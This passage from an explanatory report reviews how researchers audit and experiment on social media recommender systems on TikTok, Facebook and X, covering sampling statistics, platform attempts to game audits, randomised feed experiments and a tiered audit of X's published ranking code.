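The histories donated by the 347 TikTok volunteers mentioned earlier contained 9.2 million video views. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used these histories to examine the first 1,000 recommendations for each of the 220 people who had at least that many.

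Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as personalised if it had at least one of seven links to the user's past. For instance, its creator might have appeared in the previous 50 videos, or it might share a hashtag with one of those videos that the user had liked. Some links arise by accident because unrelated videos often carry the same popular hashtags. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos between users and found that about 20% still had a link, compared with a little over half in the real histories. For five automated accounts that behaved at random, the figure was 31%. The researchers conclude that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of the videos.

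Subtracting the accidental 20% from 50% gives the lower figure of 30%. This probably subtracts too much, because some personalised videos would also have had an accidental link. If accidental links are equally common among all videos, the personalised share *p* satisfies *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* is 37.5%.

Even the upper figure could be too low, because the method detects only links through creators, hashtags and recorded actions. TikTok may select a video because similar people enjoyed it, even if nothing in the user's own history resembles it. TikTok may also show dull videos deliberately. According to internal TikTok documents revealed by Der Spiegel and mentioned by AlgorithmWatch, the feed withheld some interesting videos because a little frustration made the app more addictive.

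The study also compared users with the most and least personalised feeds. Users in the top quarter had liked 14% of the videos in their feeds, against 3% in the bottom quarter, and 30% of the videos came from creators they followed, against 2%. Vombatkere and colleagues infer that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. But their definition of a personalised video already used likes and follows. Someone who likes many videos creates more chances for other videos to be linked to those likes, even if TikTok does not use likes to choose videos. Test accounts that differ only in how often they like videos would give better evidence.

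### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of an advertisement covers only promotion that someone pays the platform to display. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise its lipstick, that promotion is not covered. In December 2025, Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok in Germany matched either kind of promotion to minors' interests.

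The researchers used four pairs of accounts, each with one minor and one adult, and gave each pair one interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. On the first day, the accounts searched for their topic and watched, liked and bookmarked relevant videos. For the next ten days, they spent an hour a day on the For You feed and engaged only with videos on their topic. The researchers later dropped the politics pair, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that both software and people struggled to label. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising.

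The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests. The minor interested in beauty received 148 promotional videos that nobody had paid TikTok to show, and 136 of them (92%) concerned beauty. The other two minors together received 89 such videos, of which 5 (6%) concerned beauty, so the difference is 86 points. The difference was 84 points for the minor interested in fitness and 93 for the one interested in gaming. The differences for adults were also high, at 60, 67 and 87 points.

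Creators had disclosed very few of these promotions with TikTok's own labels. The recommender may have treated a lipstick endorsement like any other beauty video and shown it to someone who watches beauty videos. If so, TikTok could have produced this result without singling out minors or advertisements, and a ban that covers only paid advertisements would not prevent it.

Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok complied with the ban as it stands, but the evidence for this is weaker. The three minors received only 28 paid advertisements, compared with 515 for the adults, which suggests that TikTok limits paid advertising to minors. But 28 advertisements are too few to rule out profiling. Three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other two minors.

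### The order of comments on TikTok

Platforms personalise more than feeds. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested whether people with different politics see different comments under the same video. In April 2025, Yan and Wu trained ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning accounts, which searched for channels such as MSNBC or Fox News and watched 50 of their videos a day for at least three days. They counted the training as successful if more than 35% of an account's For You videos were political and more of these matched its assigned side than the other. The seventeen accounts that passed, along with five untrained accounts, then opened the same 65 election videos from politically neutral channels.

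All the accounts saw nearly the same comments. To measure the difference between two sets of comments, Yan and Wu divided the number of shared comments by the total number of distinct comments across the two sets, then subtracted the result from 1. Two lists of ten that share nine comments differ by 1 − 9/11, or 0.18, which is the smallest difference possible unless the lists contain the same comments. The average was below 0.08 for every video, so more than half of all pairs of accounts must have seen the same top ten comments.

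The order varied more, but accounts with the same politics also saw different orders. Yan and Wu therefore ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their lists differed and calculated:

**R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)**

N is the number of accounts. Two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts make six pairs. If the two same-side pairs are the most alike, they have ranks 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The other four have ranks 3 to 6, which average 4.5, so R is (4.5 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1. If the same-side pairs have ranks 1 and 6, both averages are 3.5 and R is 0. In the audit, R was close to zero for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of them.

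It is less clear whether TikTok moved comments that agreed with the user towards the top. Only five of the videos with strongly personalised comment order had enough comments from both sides to examine this, and all five came from one channel. On some of these videos, right-leaning accounts tended to see right-leaning comments higher up, but the results for left-leaning comments were mixed.

### How many users and how many videos

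Suppose an auditor looks through the histories of 300 randomly chosen users and finds no run of twelve diet videos. Other users could still be getting such runs. If a proportion *p* of all users get them, the chance of finding none among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. With 300 users, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% would be a million people. To bring the limit down to one user in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 histories with no such run.

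This rule assumes a random sample of users, but volunteers are not a random sample and test accounts are not users. If an audit with 300 test accounts finds nothing, the 1% limit applies only to accounts that behave as those did.

Collecting more videos per person is easier than recruiting more people, but it adds less than it seems to. Once an auditor knows that half of Ines's first hundred videos were about dieting, the next hundred will hold few surprises. Statisticians describe this with a within-user correlation, which is 0 if videos from the same user are no more alike than videos from different users, and 1 if each user's videos are all of one type. The number of independent videos that a sample is worth is:

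**total videos ÷ (1 + (videos per user − 1) × correlation)**

With 200 videos from each of 500 users and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 100,000 videos give about as much information as 4,800 independent ones. The table shows other ways to collect 100,000 videos.

| Users | Videos from each | Total videos | Worth, at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | about 500 |
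| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | about 4,800 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | about 34,500 |

If 10% of the videos in the 500-user sample are about dieting, the margin of error is about 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 100,000 independent videos. The auditor cannot fix this by collecting longer histories from the same users, because the sample can never give more precision than 500 ÷ 0.1 = 5,000 independent videos would.

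Morosini and colleagues accounted for a similar problem. Accounts that share a persona tend to see similar posts, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty of their amplification figures by resampling whole personas rather than individual posts. With 14 personas, the interval for toxic posts runs from +14.4% to +69.7%, which is very wide for a study with more than 200,000 exposures.

Solarova and colleagues used only one account for each combination of age and interest, but their significance tests treated every advertisement as independent. The accounts of all three minors showed the same very large gap between matching and non-matching topics, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The smaller difference between minors and adults rests on only three pairs of accounts, and TikTok might have shown any of them unusual content.

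### How audits go wrong

Platforms look for automated accounts, so an audit may lose many of its test accounts. In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, more than a quarter of the planned accounts failed at verification, and the rest were active for a median of 12 days out of 24. Losses do the most damage when they differ between the groups being compared, but in this audit the four conditions had similar averages, between 12.8 and 13.4 active days. This makes the comparison between conditions more reliable, although X could still have been serving unusual feeds to all the accounts it suspected.

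An audit can also find nothing because its accounts never gave the platform a clear signal. In a pilot test, Yan and Wu's accounts watched partisan videos without searching for them, and their feeds hardly became more political. The researchers checked the feeds before studying the comments. Otherwise, they might have mistaken the lack of a clear signal for evidence that TikTok did not personalise comments.

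Aarne tried to repeat the Wall Street Journal's test in Finland and found little or no personalisation, but the same doubt applies to this result. TikTok had announced in December 2021 that it would diversify recommendations on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting, and Aarne thinks a change to the system is the most likely explanation. But the accounts' activity might also have failed to show their intended interests. An auditor can tell these explanations apart more easily by including some accounts with an interest the platform has no reason to restrict, such as cooking. If those feeds don't change either, the problem is probably in how the accounts were used to signal interests.

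A log of the test accounts' actions can show whether they behave oddly. Morosini and colleagues' accounts opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw and followed only 13 authors in about 243,000 decisions, and few people use X like that. An auditor could compare such a log with donated histories before the main test to see what to adjust. All three of the test-account studies from 2026 also used a web browser, while AlgorithmWatch notes that most people use mobile apps, where the recommender may work differently.

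Labelling errors usually make a difference between feeds look smaller. Suppose diet videos make up 10% of one feed and 5% of another, a ratio of 2. Software that catches 90% of diet videos and wrongly flags 5% of the others would report 13.5% and 9.25%, a ratio of about 1.5. If the software makes more mistakes on one feed than on the other, it can also report a difference that doesn't exist. The auditor should therefore check a sample from every group by hand. Solarova and colleagues did this with 113 videos, and one person agreed with the software on the type of advertisement in 90.3% of cases and another in 88.5%. Yan and Wu's software matched the agreed human labels on 84 of 100 comments.

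Test accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that the DSA's rules on data access permit this for research into systemic risks, while Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite an American court decision from 2018. Platforms can still close the accounts, even if the legal argument is sound. Auditors also have to consider that a test account's likes may affect what the platform recommends to other users. Partly for that reason, Yan and Wu's accounts liked and followed nobody.

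### Platforms that recognise a test

A company could also give suspected test accounts a better feed than other users get. Research on this problem is mostly about what a company could do, and is not evidence that any company has done it.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who gets all the data through one interface that the company controls. If the company knows which requests come from the auditor and what the auditor will calculate, it can return answers that meet the required standard while showing other users something different. The paper proves that the auditor cannot detect this from the interface alone, and proposes comparing the answers with a second source. For a feed, that source could be donated data. Suppose diet videos make up 5% of the feeds of test accounts registered as sixteen-year-olds, but 20% of the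 feeds donated by real sixteen-year-olds with similar habits. The company may be treating the test accounts differently, or the volunteers may be unusual, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

The company might also behave well during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes what a manipulation-proof audit would need. The auditor has to choose questions so that any model giving the same answers would score almost the same on what the audit measures, such as unequal treatment of two groups. If the company then changed its model but kept those answers the same, the result would change little. The auditor may have to adapt each question to the previous answers, which most published audits of web platforms do not do.

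This guarantee depends on the company's new model giving the same answers to the old questions. Feeds keep changing because they depend on new posts and the platform keeps retraining its model. For feeds, the practical equivalent is to repeat the audit at times the company cannot predict.

Auditors can also use what they already know about a platform to judge whether its answers are honest. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies how far this helps in the worst case, where the company receives all the questions at once and can recognise every one. It also requires that the auditor never accuse an honest platform. The same approach could be applied to TikTok, where likes and watch time are known to influence the feed. An auditor might be suspicious if accounts that finish and like every diet video get no more of them than accounts that skip them all, but would first have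 to rule out TikTok's announced limits on diet videos as the cause.

A company that cannot recognise the test accounts may still know how the auditor labels videos. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that can replace harmful items with versions that are just as harmful but score better in the audit. For example, creators might caption an extreme diet as "wellness", and the platform could favour those videos. The paper proposes that auditors publish in advance which items count as equivalent, so that changing the wording does not improve the score. It tests the idea only on synthetic data and does not claim that the method is ready for audits on the scale the DSA requires.

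## Changing feeds in experiments to see what they do to people

Suppose 1,000 teenagers donate their TikTok histories, and those who saw the most diet videos are the least happy with their bodies. The videos may have made them unhappy, or they may have already been unhappy and lingered on diet videos, so TikTok showed them more. Or a remark at school may have led them both to feel unhappy and to watch diet videos. The histories would look the same in all three cases. Test accounts can't settle the question either, even when a language model plays the user, because they have no body image for a feed to change.

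To know how Ines's feed affected her, an overseer would have to compare her with how she would have been with a different feed. Nobody can observe both. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A randomised experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning each participant to either the usual feed or a changed one. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally anxious, studious or sporty at the start, even if nobody measured those things. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the change to the feed is the likely cause.

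Researchers can't tell from the difference between the groups' averages what the feed did to Ines, and opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they did for some of the personas on X. Researchers usually count people in the group the computer assigned them to, even if they ignored the instructions, because otherwise the groups might differ in how obedient their members are.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

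For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from people's feeds to see whether this changed what those people posted. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 users. Facebook withheld posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being withheld each time the user loaded the feed. Facebook also withheld a similar share of posts at random from two control groups, because seeing fewer posts might itself change what people write.

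When Facebook withheld positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it withheld negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers usually call small and too small to detect in an experiment with a few thousand people.

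Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they measured only the words people posted. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep good news to herself, or post something sympathetic, without feeling any worse. The researchers argue that people were not simply copying their friends, since withholding positive posts also led to more negative words. This rules out copying as the whole explanation, but people may still have changed what they posted out of tact.

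Facebook did not ask anyone to join this experiment. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy, required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers were based, had decided that its ethics programme for human research did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After complaints, Verma, the editor of the journal that published the paper, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no obligation to follow the US federal policy on research with people. Under that policy, a university would usually have needed participants' consent for the same test. Verma did not withdraw the paper, but he was still concerned that Facebook might not have respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

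### Chronological feeds in the 2020 US election

Facebook's owner, Meta, later worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election, this time with users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a random group of Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the usual one.

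The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarisation or political knowledge. In a commentary on the election experiments, Cunningham (2023) suggests reading "no effect" as "no effect larger than 0.03 standard deviations". Many readers had taken the result to mean that the algorithm had no effect on politics, and he complains that the discussion paid too little attention to numbers.

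Meta paid for the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works. But according to the paper, Meta had no right to approve it before publication.

#### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the control group's feed.

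The objection applies most directly to Guess and colleagues' finding that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views after the election on 3 November.

A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes might matter. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed averaged 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% during the last 51 of the study's 91 days, it would have averaged about 68 without them. The ranked feed would then have had 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, rather than 41% less. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently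 and a surge of rumours after the election may have hidden part of the drop.

The dates of the changes are also uncertain. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo that covers only 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson helped to write the memo for a committee of the US House of Representatives. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that the post was hate speech or incitement. Facebook withdrew it in early December and brought it back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Another measure, which demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, ended on 30 November. These changes meant that the control group's feed changed again before the study was over.

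Jackson reports that the study's researchers stand by their process and results, and point out that they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two of the project's researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), answered a related charge in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data but rejected the claim that the project had let Meta control how it coded its variables. Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

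The random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the chronological feed and whatever Facebook was running in those three months. But Facebook did not run its ordinary algorithm for all of that time, so the study is weaker evidence of that algorithm's effects. If Meta published the dates and effects of all 63 changes, researchers could analyse the periods separately.

### Reordering X without the company's help

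Researchers can change a feed without the platform's permission by altering it in the user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study published in *Science* in 2025. The 1,256 people who completed the study had agreed to install a browser extension. When they opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts X sent and passed them to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

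The team ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts in the other. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and answered occasional questions in the feed about their emotions.

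| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

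The two experiments produced opposite results of similar size, which makes a fluke less likely. But the 95% confidence interval for the first change in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The emotional effects had faded by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

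*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to feed experiments that use browser extensions, notes that researchers have little access to the inventory, meaning all the posts a platform might have shown. Piccardi and colleagues therefore had to take their additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Their results are good evidence of what hostile posts do to people over a week, but they don't measure what X's algorithm does, because some hostile posts would also appear in a chronological feed.

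### Turning X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X lets users switch between the two feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

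Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using For You and 24% the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure what happens both when people start using the algorithm and when they stop. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
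| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to For You thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among people who had been on For You, switching to the chronological feed did not shift opinion the other way. A small sample can't explain this, because this group was about three times as large.

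Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. For You contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to For You were more likely to start following conservative activists. Those activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too, so turning off the algorithm would not have removed them. People who switched from For You to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts.

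Users who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and keener on news than the rest. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as a desire for control. The political effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Because the team worked independently of X, it had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on their assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

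### Testing five new rankings for six months

The longest of these experiments tested rankings that no platform was using. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues invited researchers to submit competing designs that might make social media better for society. They chose three entries, added two designs of their own, and tested all five with a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the analysis covered 9,386 consenting adults.

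- Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. One of these also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected people in both parties to find valuable.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

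Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this is similar to the 2.1-degree change in the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, but that change was in warmth towards the other party alone. Part of the 1.5 degrees in the newer study came from people cooling towards their own party.

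With these rankings, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly when the rankings added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. So X may be able to reduce hostility a little without users spending less time there. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

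Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three showed significant effects. If the rankings had done nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 40%, but the chance of three or more would be only about 1%. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, though the evidence for less hostility is weaker than the evidence for worse experiences. Survey responses fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 at the end, but the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

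### Why the results seem to conflict

The results conflict less when compared by size. On Cunningham's reading, the 2020 experiments found no effect larger than 0.03 standard deviations, while Stray and colleagues found one of 0.027. Both can be right, and the headlines "algorithms don't polarise" and "algorithms do polarise" could be based on almost the same number.

The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removes ranking but keeps whatever hostile posts a user's friends and followed accounts write, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted those posts directly. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) instead studied the effect of leaving a platform. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, they found that people who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an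 index of happiness.

Switching something off may not undo the effects of having switched it on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who stop using a language-learning app for a week after years of use. They will forget hardly anything, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. The 2020 study removed an algorithm from people most of whom had used it for years, so it could not detect any lasting effect the algorithm had already had. Gauthier and colleagues' results are what one would expect if such effects exist.

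Short experiments can even show an effect in the wrong direction. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a trial that ended there would make smoking look healthy. A teenager who loses her usual videos might be miserable for two weeks but better off after a year. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was long enough for people to adjust, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. That may be true of habits such as time spent on the app, but it is less convincing for a teenager's view of her body, which may take years to form.

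Changing one person's feed also has different effects from changing everyone's, because people influence their friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some US users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced 60,000 additional votes among the people who got it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals who had the feature with those who didn't would have detected less than a fifth of the total.

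Such spillovers can also make the measured effect too small. If Ines's new feed shows her fewer diet videos, she may send fewer to a friend in the control group, whose feed is supposed to be unchanged. This reduces the difference between the two girls. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce hostility by more than their experiment did, partly because politicians and other creators would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Creators might equally learn to imitate whatever the new ranking favours.

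Finally, platforms change. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments, because Facebook and Instagram are no longer the same products. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed after the data were collected. Gauthier and colleagues' results have a similar limit, because X has replaced its ranking model since 2023.

### From a small average to a number of people

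Even an effect of 0.027 standard deviations can matter when a platform applies a change to everyone. Suppose 100 million adults use a platform, their hostility scores follow a bell curve, and "very hostile" means at least one standard deviation above the average. About 15.9% of them, or 15.9 million people, are very hostile. If a new ranking lowers everyone's score by 0.027 standard deviations, the share falls to about 15.2%, which is about 640,000 fewer people.

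Conversely, a campaigner could accuse the platform of keeping 640,000 people very hostile by refusing to change its ranking. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would not prove harm.

Each of those people moved from just above the line to just below it. If a standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, they moved by less than one point, and probably neither they nor their neighbours would notice. The number of people also depends on where the line is. If "very hostile" meant two standard deviations above the average, the same shift would move only about 140,000 people below it.

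The calculation also assumes that everyone changes by the same amount. The same average could come from a few people changing a lot while most didn't change, which could matter much more, or from some becoming more hostile and others less. The calculation then applies a result from American volunteers on desktop computers to everyone who uses the platform, even though the original estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

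Most importantly, a higher hostility score doesn't by itself show that someone has been harmed. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for political violence. To claim harm, an overseer would have to link the score to something that damages people's lives, and show that the existing ranking made people more hostile than a reasonable baseline feed would have. The new ranking's slightly better results don't establish that.

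### What an overseer should require

Both the company and outside researchers should be able to run experiments. A company can change the feed on phones, where people use social media most, and can assign whole groups of connected users to the same feed, which limits spillovers between the groups. But it can also decide whether a test happens at all. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a New York University research centre, notes that companies and outside researchers rarely collaborate on such experiments. Jackson quotes the ombudsman for the 2020 project, who described it as "independence by permission". An overseer should ask for an outside team that chooses the question, holds the data and can publish whatever it finds, while the company's engineers carry out the change. Outside researchers can then run smaller tests with a browser extension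 to check whether the results hold up without the company's involvement.

The team should register its plan before it sees any results. The plan should name the feeds it will compare, the main outcomes, the length of the test and the smallest effect that would matter. That last choice determines how many people the experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison needs roughly this many:

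**people in each group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²**

Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, like the shift in political attitudes on X, takes about 1,100 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400. Measuring the same people before and after the change reduces these numbers, sometimes by a lot. A company that tests a few hundred users and reports "no significant effect" has shown very little, so an overseer should also ask for the confidence interval.

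It is not enough for researchers to register an experiment if the company can change the control feed without telling them. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms, even when researchers have registered the experiment. An overseer should require the company to log when each ranking change started and ended, what share of users it reached and what effect was expected. For routine updates, the log could record which model version served each participant. The company need not publish every detail during the test, but the researchers need the log before they interpret the results.

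Researchers should tell participants that the study may change their feed, what kinds of content they may see more of, what data will be collected, and that they can leave at any time. They need not reveal which group each person is in, since that could affect the answers, but they should explain it afterwards. Accepting a platform's terms of service years earlier is not informed consent. The later experiments on X show that asking people for consent is practical, although those who volunteer may differ from other users.

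Consent is hardest to obtain for the people an overseer may worry about most, such as teenagers. No ethics committee should let researchers add extreme diet videos to the feeds of sixteen-year-olds to see who becomes ill. Researchers can more safely remove such videos from some teenagers' feeds, if the teenagers and their parents agree. If those teenagers then do better than the others, that is good evidence for making the change. If they do no better, the videos may still have harmed them before the experiment began, because harm can persist after its cause is removed.

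## Reading the code and the model

In an experiment, switching on X's For You feed shifted some people's political priorities. The feed contained more conservative posts, but the experiment could not show which part of X's software was responsible. The cause could be how X gathers candidate posts, the weights its staff chose, an advantage for paying accounts, or the ranking model's predictions. An auditor who can read the code can list such possibilities and rule some out.

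Few algorithm audits have examined source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits in which only one did, and it dealt with news apps. Their own audit covers X's older code base, twitter/the-algorithm, after its September 2025 update.

### Working backwards from the timeline

The older code base has about 615,000 lines, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services that call one another. Reading it from beginning to end would take too long and would miss much of what determines a feed, because X keeps many weights, thresholds and instructions to its language model elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it.

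1. They listed the components that X describes as live or new, using its help pages and posts by its staff. These statements told them where to look, but every finding had to come from the code.
2. They opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component on the list.
3. They checked that the pipeline X registers for For You actually reaches the component, and set aside any code that nothing calls.
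4. They traced each piece of information the component uses back to its source, until they found the source or the trail left the published code.
5. They graded the component and recorded every dead-end, a point where the published code depends on a model, setting or data source that X did not publish.

The two researchers used an AI model, Claude, to find definitions and trace references, then checked every claim themselves against one fixed version of the code. An overseer with a small staff could work the same way.

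### Four grades of visibility

Bekavac and Mayer grade each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect.

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example from X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula for an account's reputation score |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
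| III: interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer, and how it uses the answer | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation score starts from an account's PageRank, a number that is higher when well-connected accounts follow that account. The code computes 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. An account with a PageRank of 0.000001 scores 58, and one with ten times as much scores 70, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. An auditor can work this out without asking X. But the 2025 timeline uses the score only as one of the ranking model's many inputs, so the auditor still doesn't know whether a score of 70 is better for an account than 58.

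The tier II factor is 0.75 in the published code, but X can change it while the system is running and can set different values for different groups of users. If X has set it to 1, the factor does not lower the scores of posts from strangers.

The auditor can see that the code can remove a post if Grok labels it as spam, but not how Grok produces that label.

The evergreen table is even harder to assess. Bekavac and Mayer could tell from the surrounding code that X selects some posts and videos for extra routes into people's feeds, but not who selects them or by what criteria. These routes are off by default in For You, and the main ranking pipeline drops every post older than 48 hours, so the evergreen label may have little effect in that feed.

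### Following one reply

Bekavac and Mayer trace a reply from an account with a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of its Premium subscription. The viewer, who could be Marta, does not follow that account.

Any of about 35 sources might retrieve the reply. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each one supplies, so an auditor can't tell how likely the reply was to become a candidate. The next check is completely visible in the code, which rejects the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, if it is a duplicate, or if Marta has already seen it.

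The code then collects information about the reply from systems that X did not publish. It gets the author's checkmark status from X's user database, another service's score for how well the reply matches Marta's interests, and Grok's labels if X has switched them on. The code passes a record that includes the checkmark to Navi, the older system's default ranking model, which X did not publish either. Navi returns 15 probabilities.

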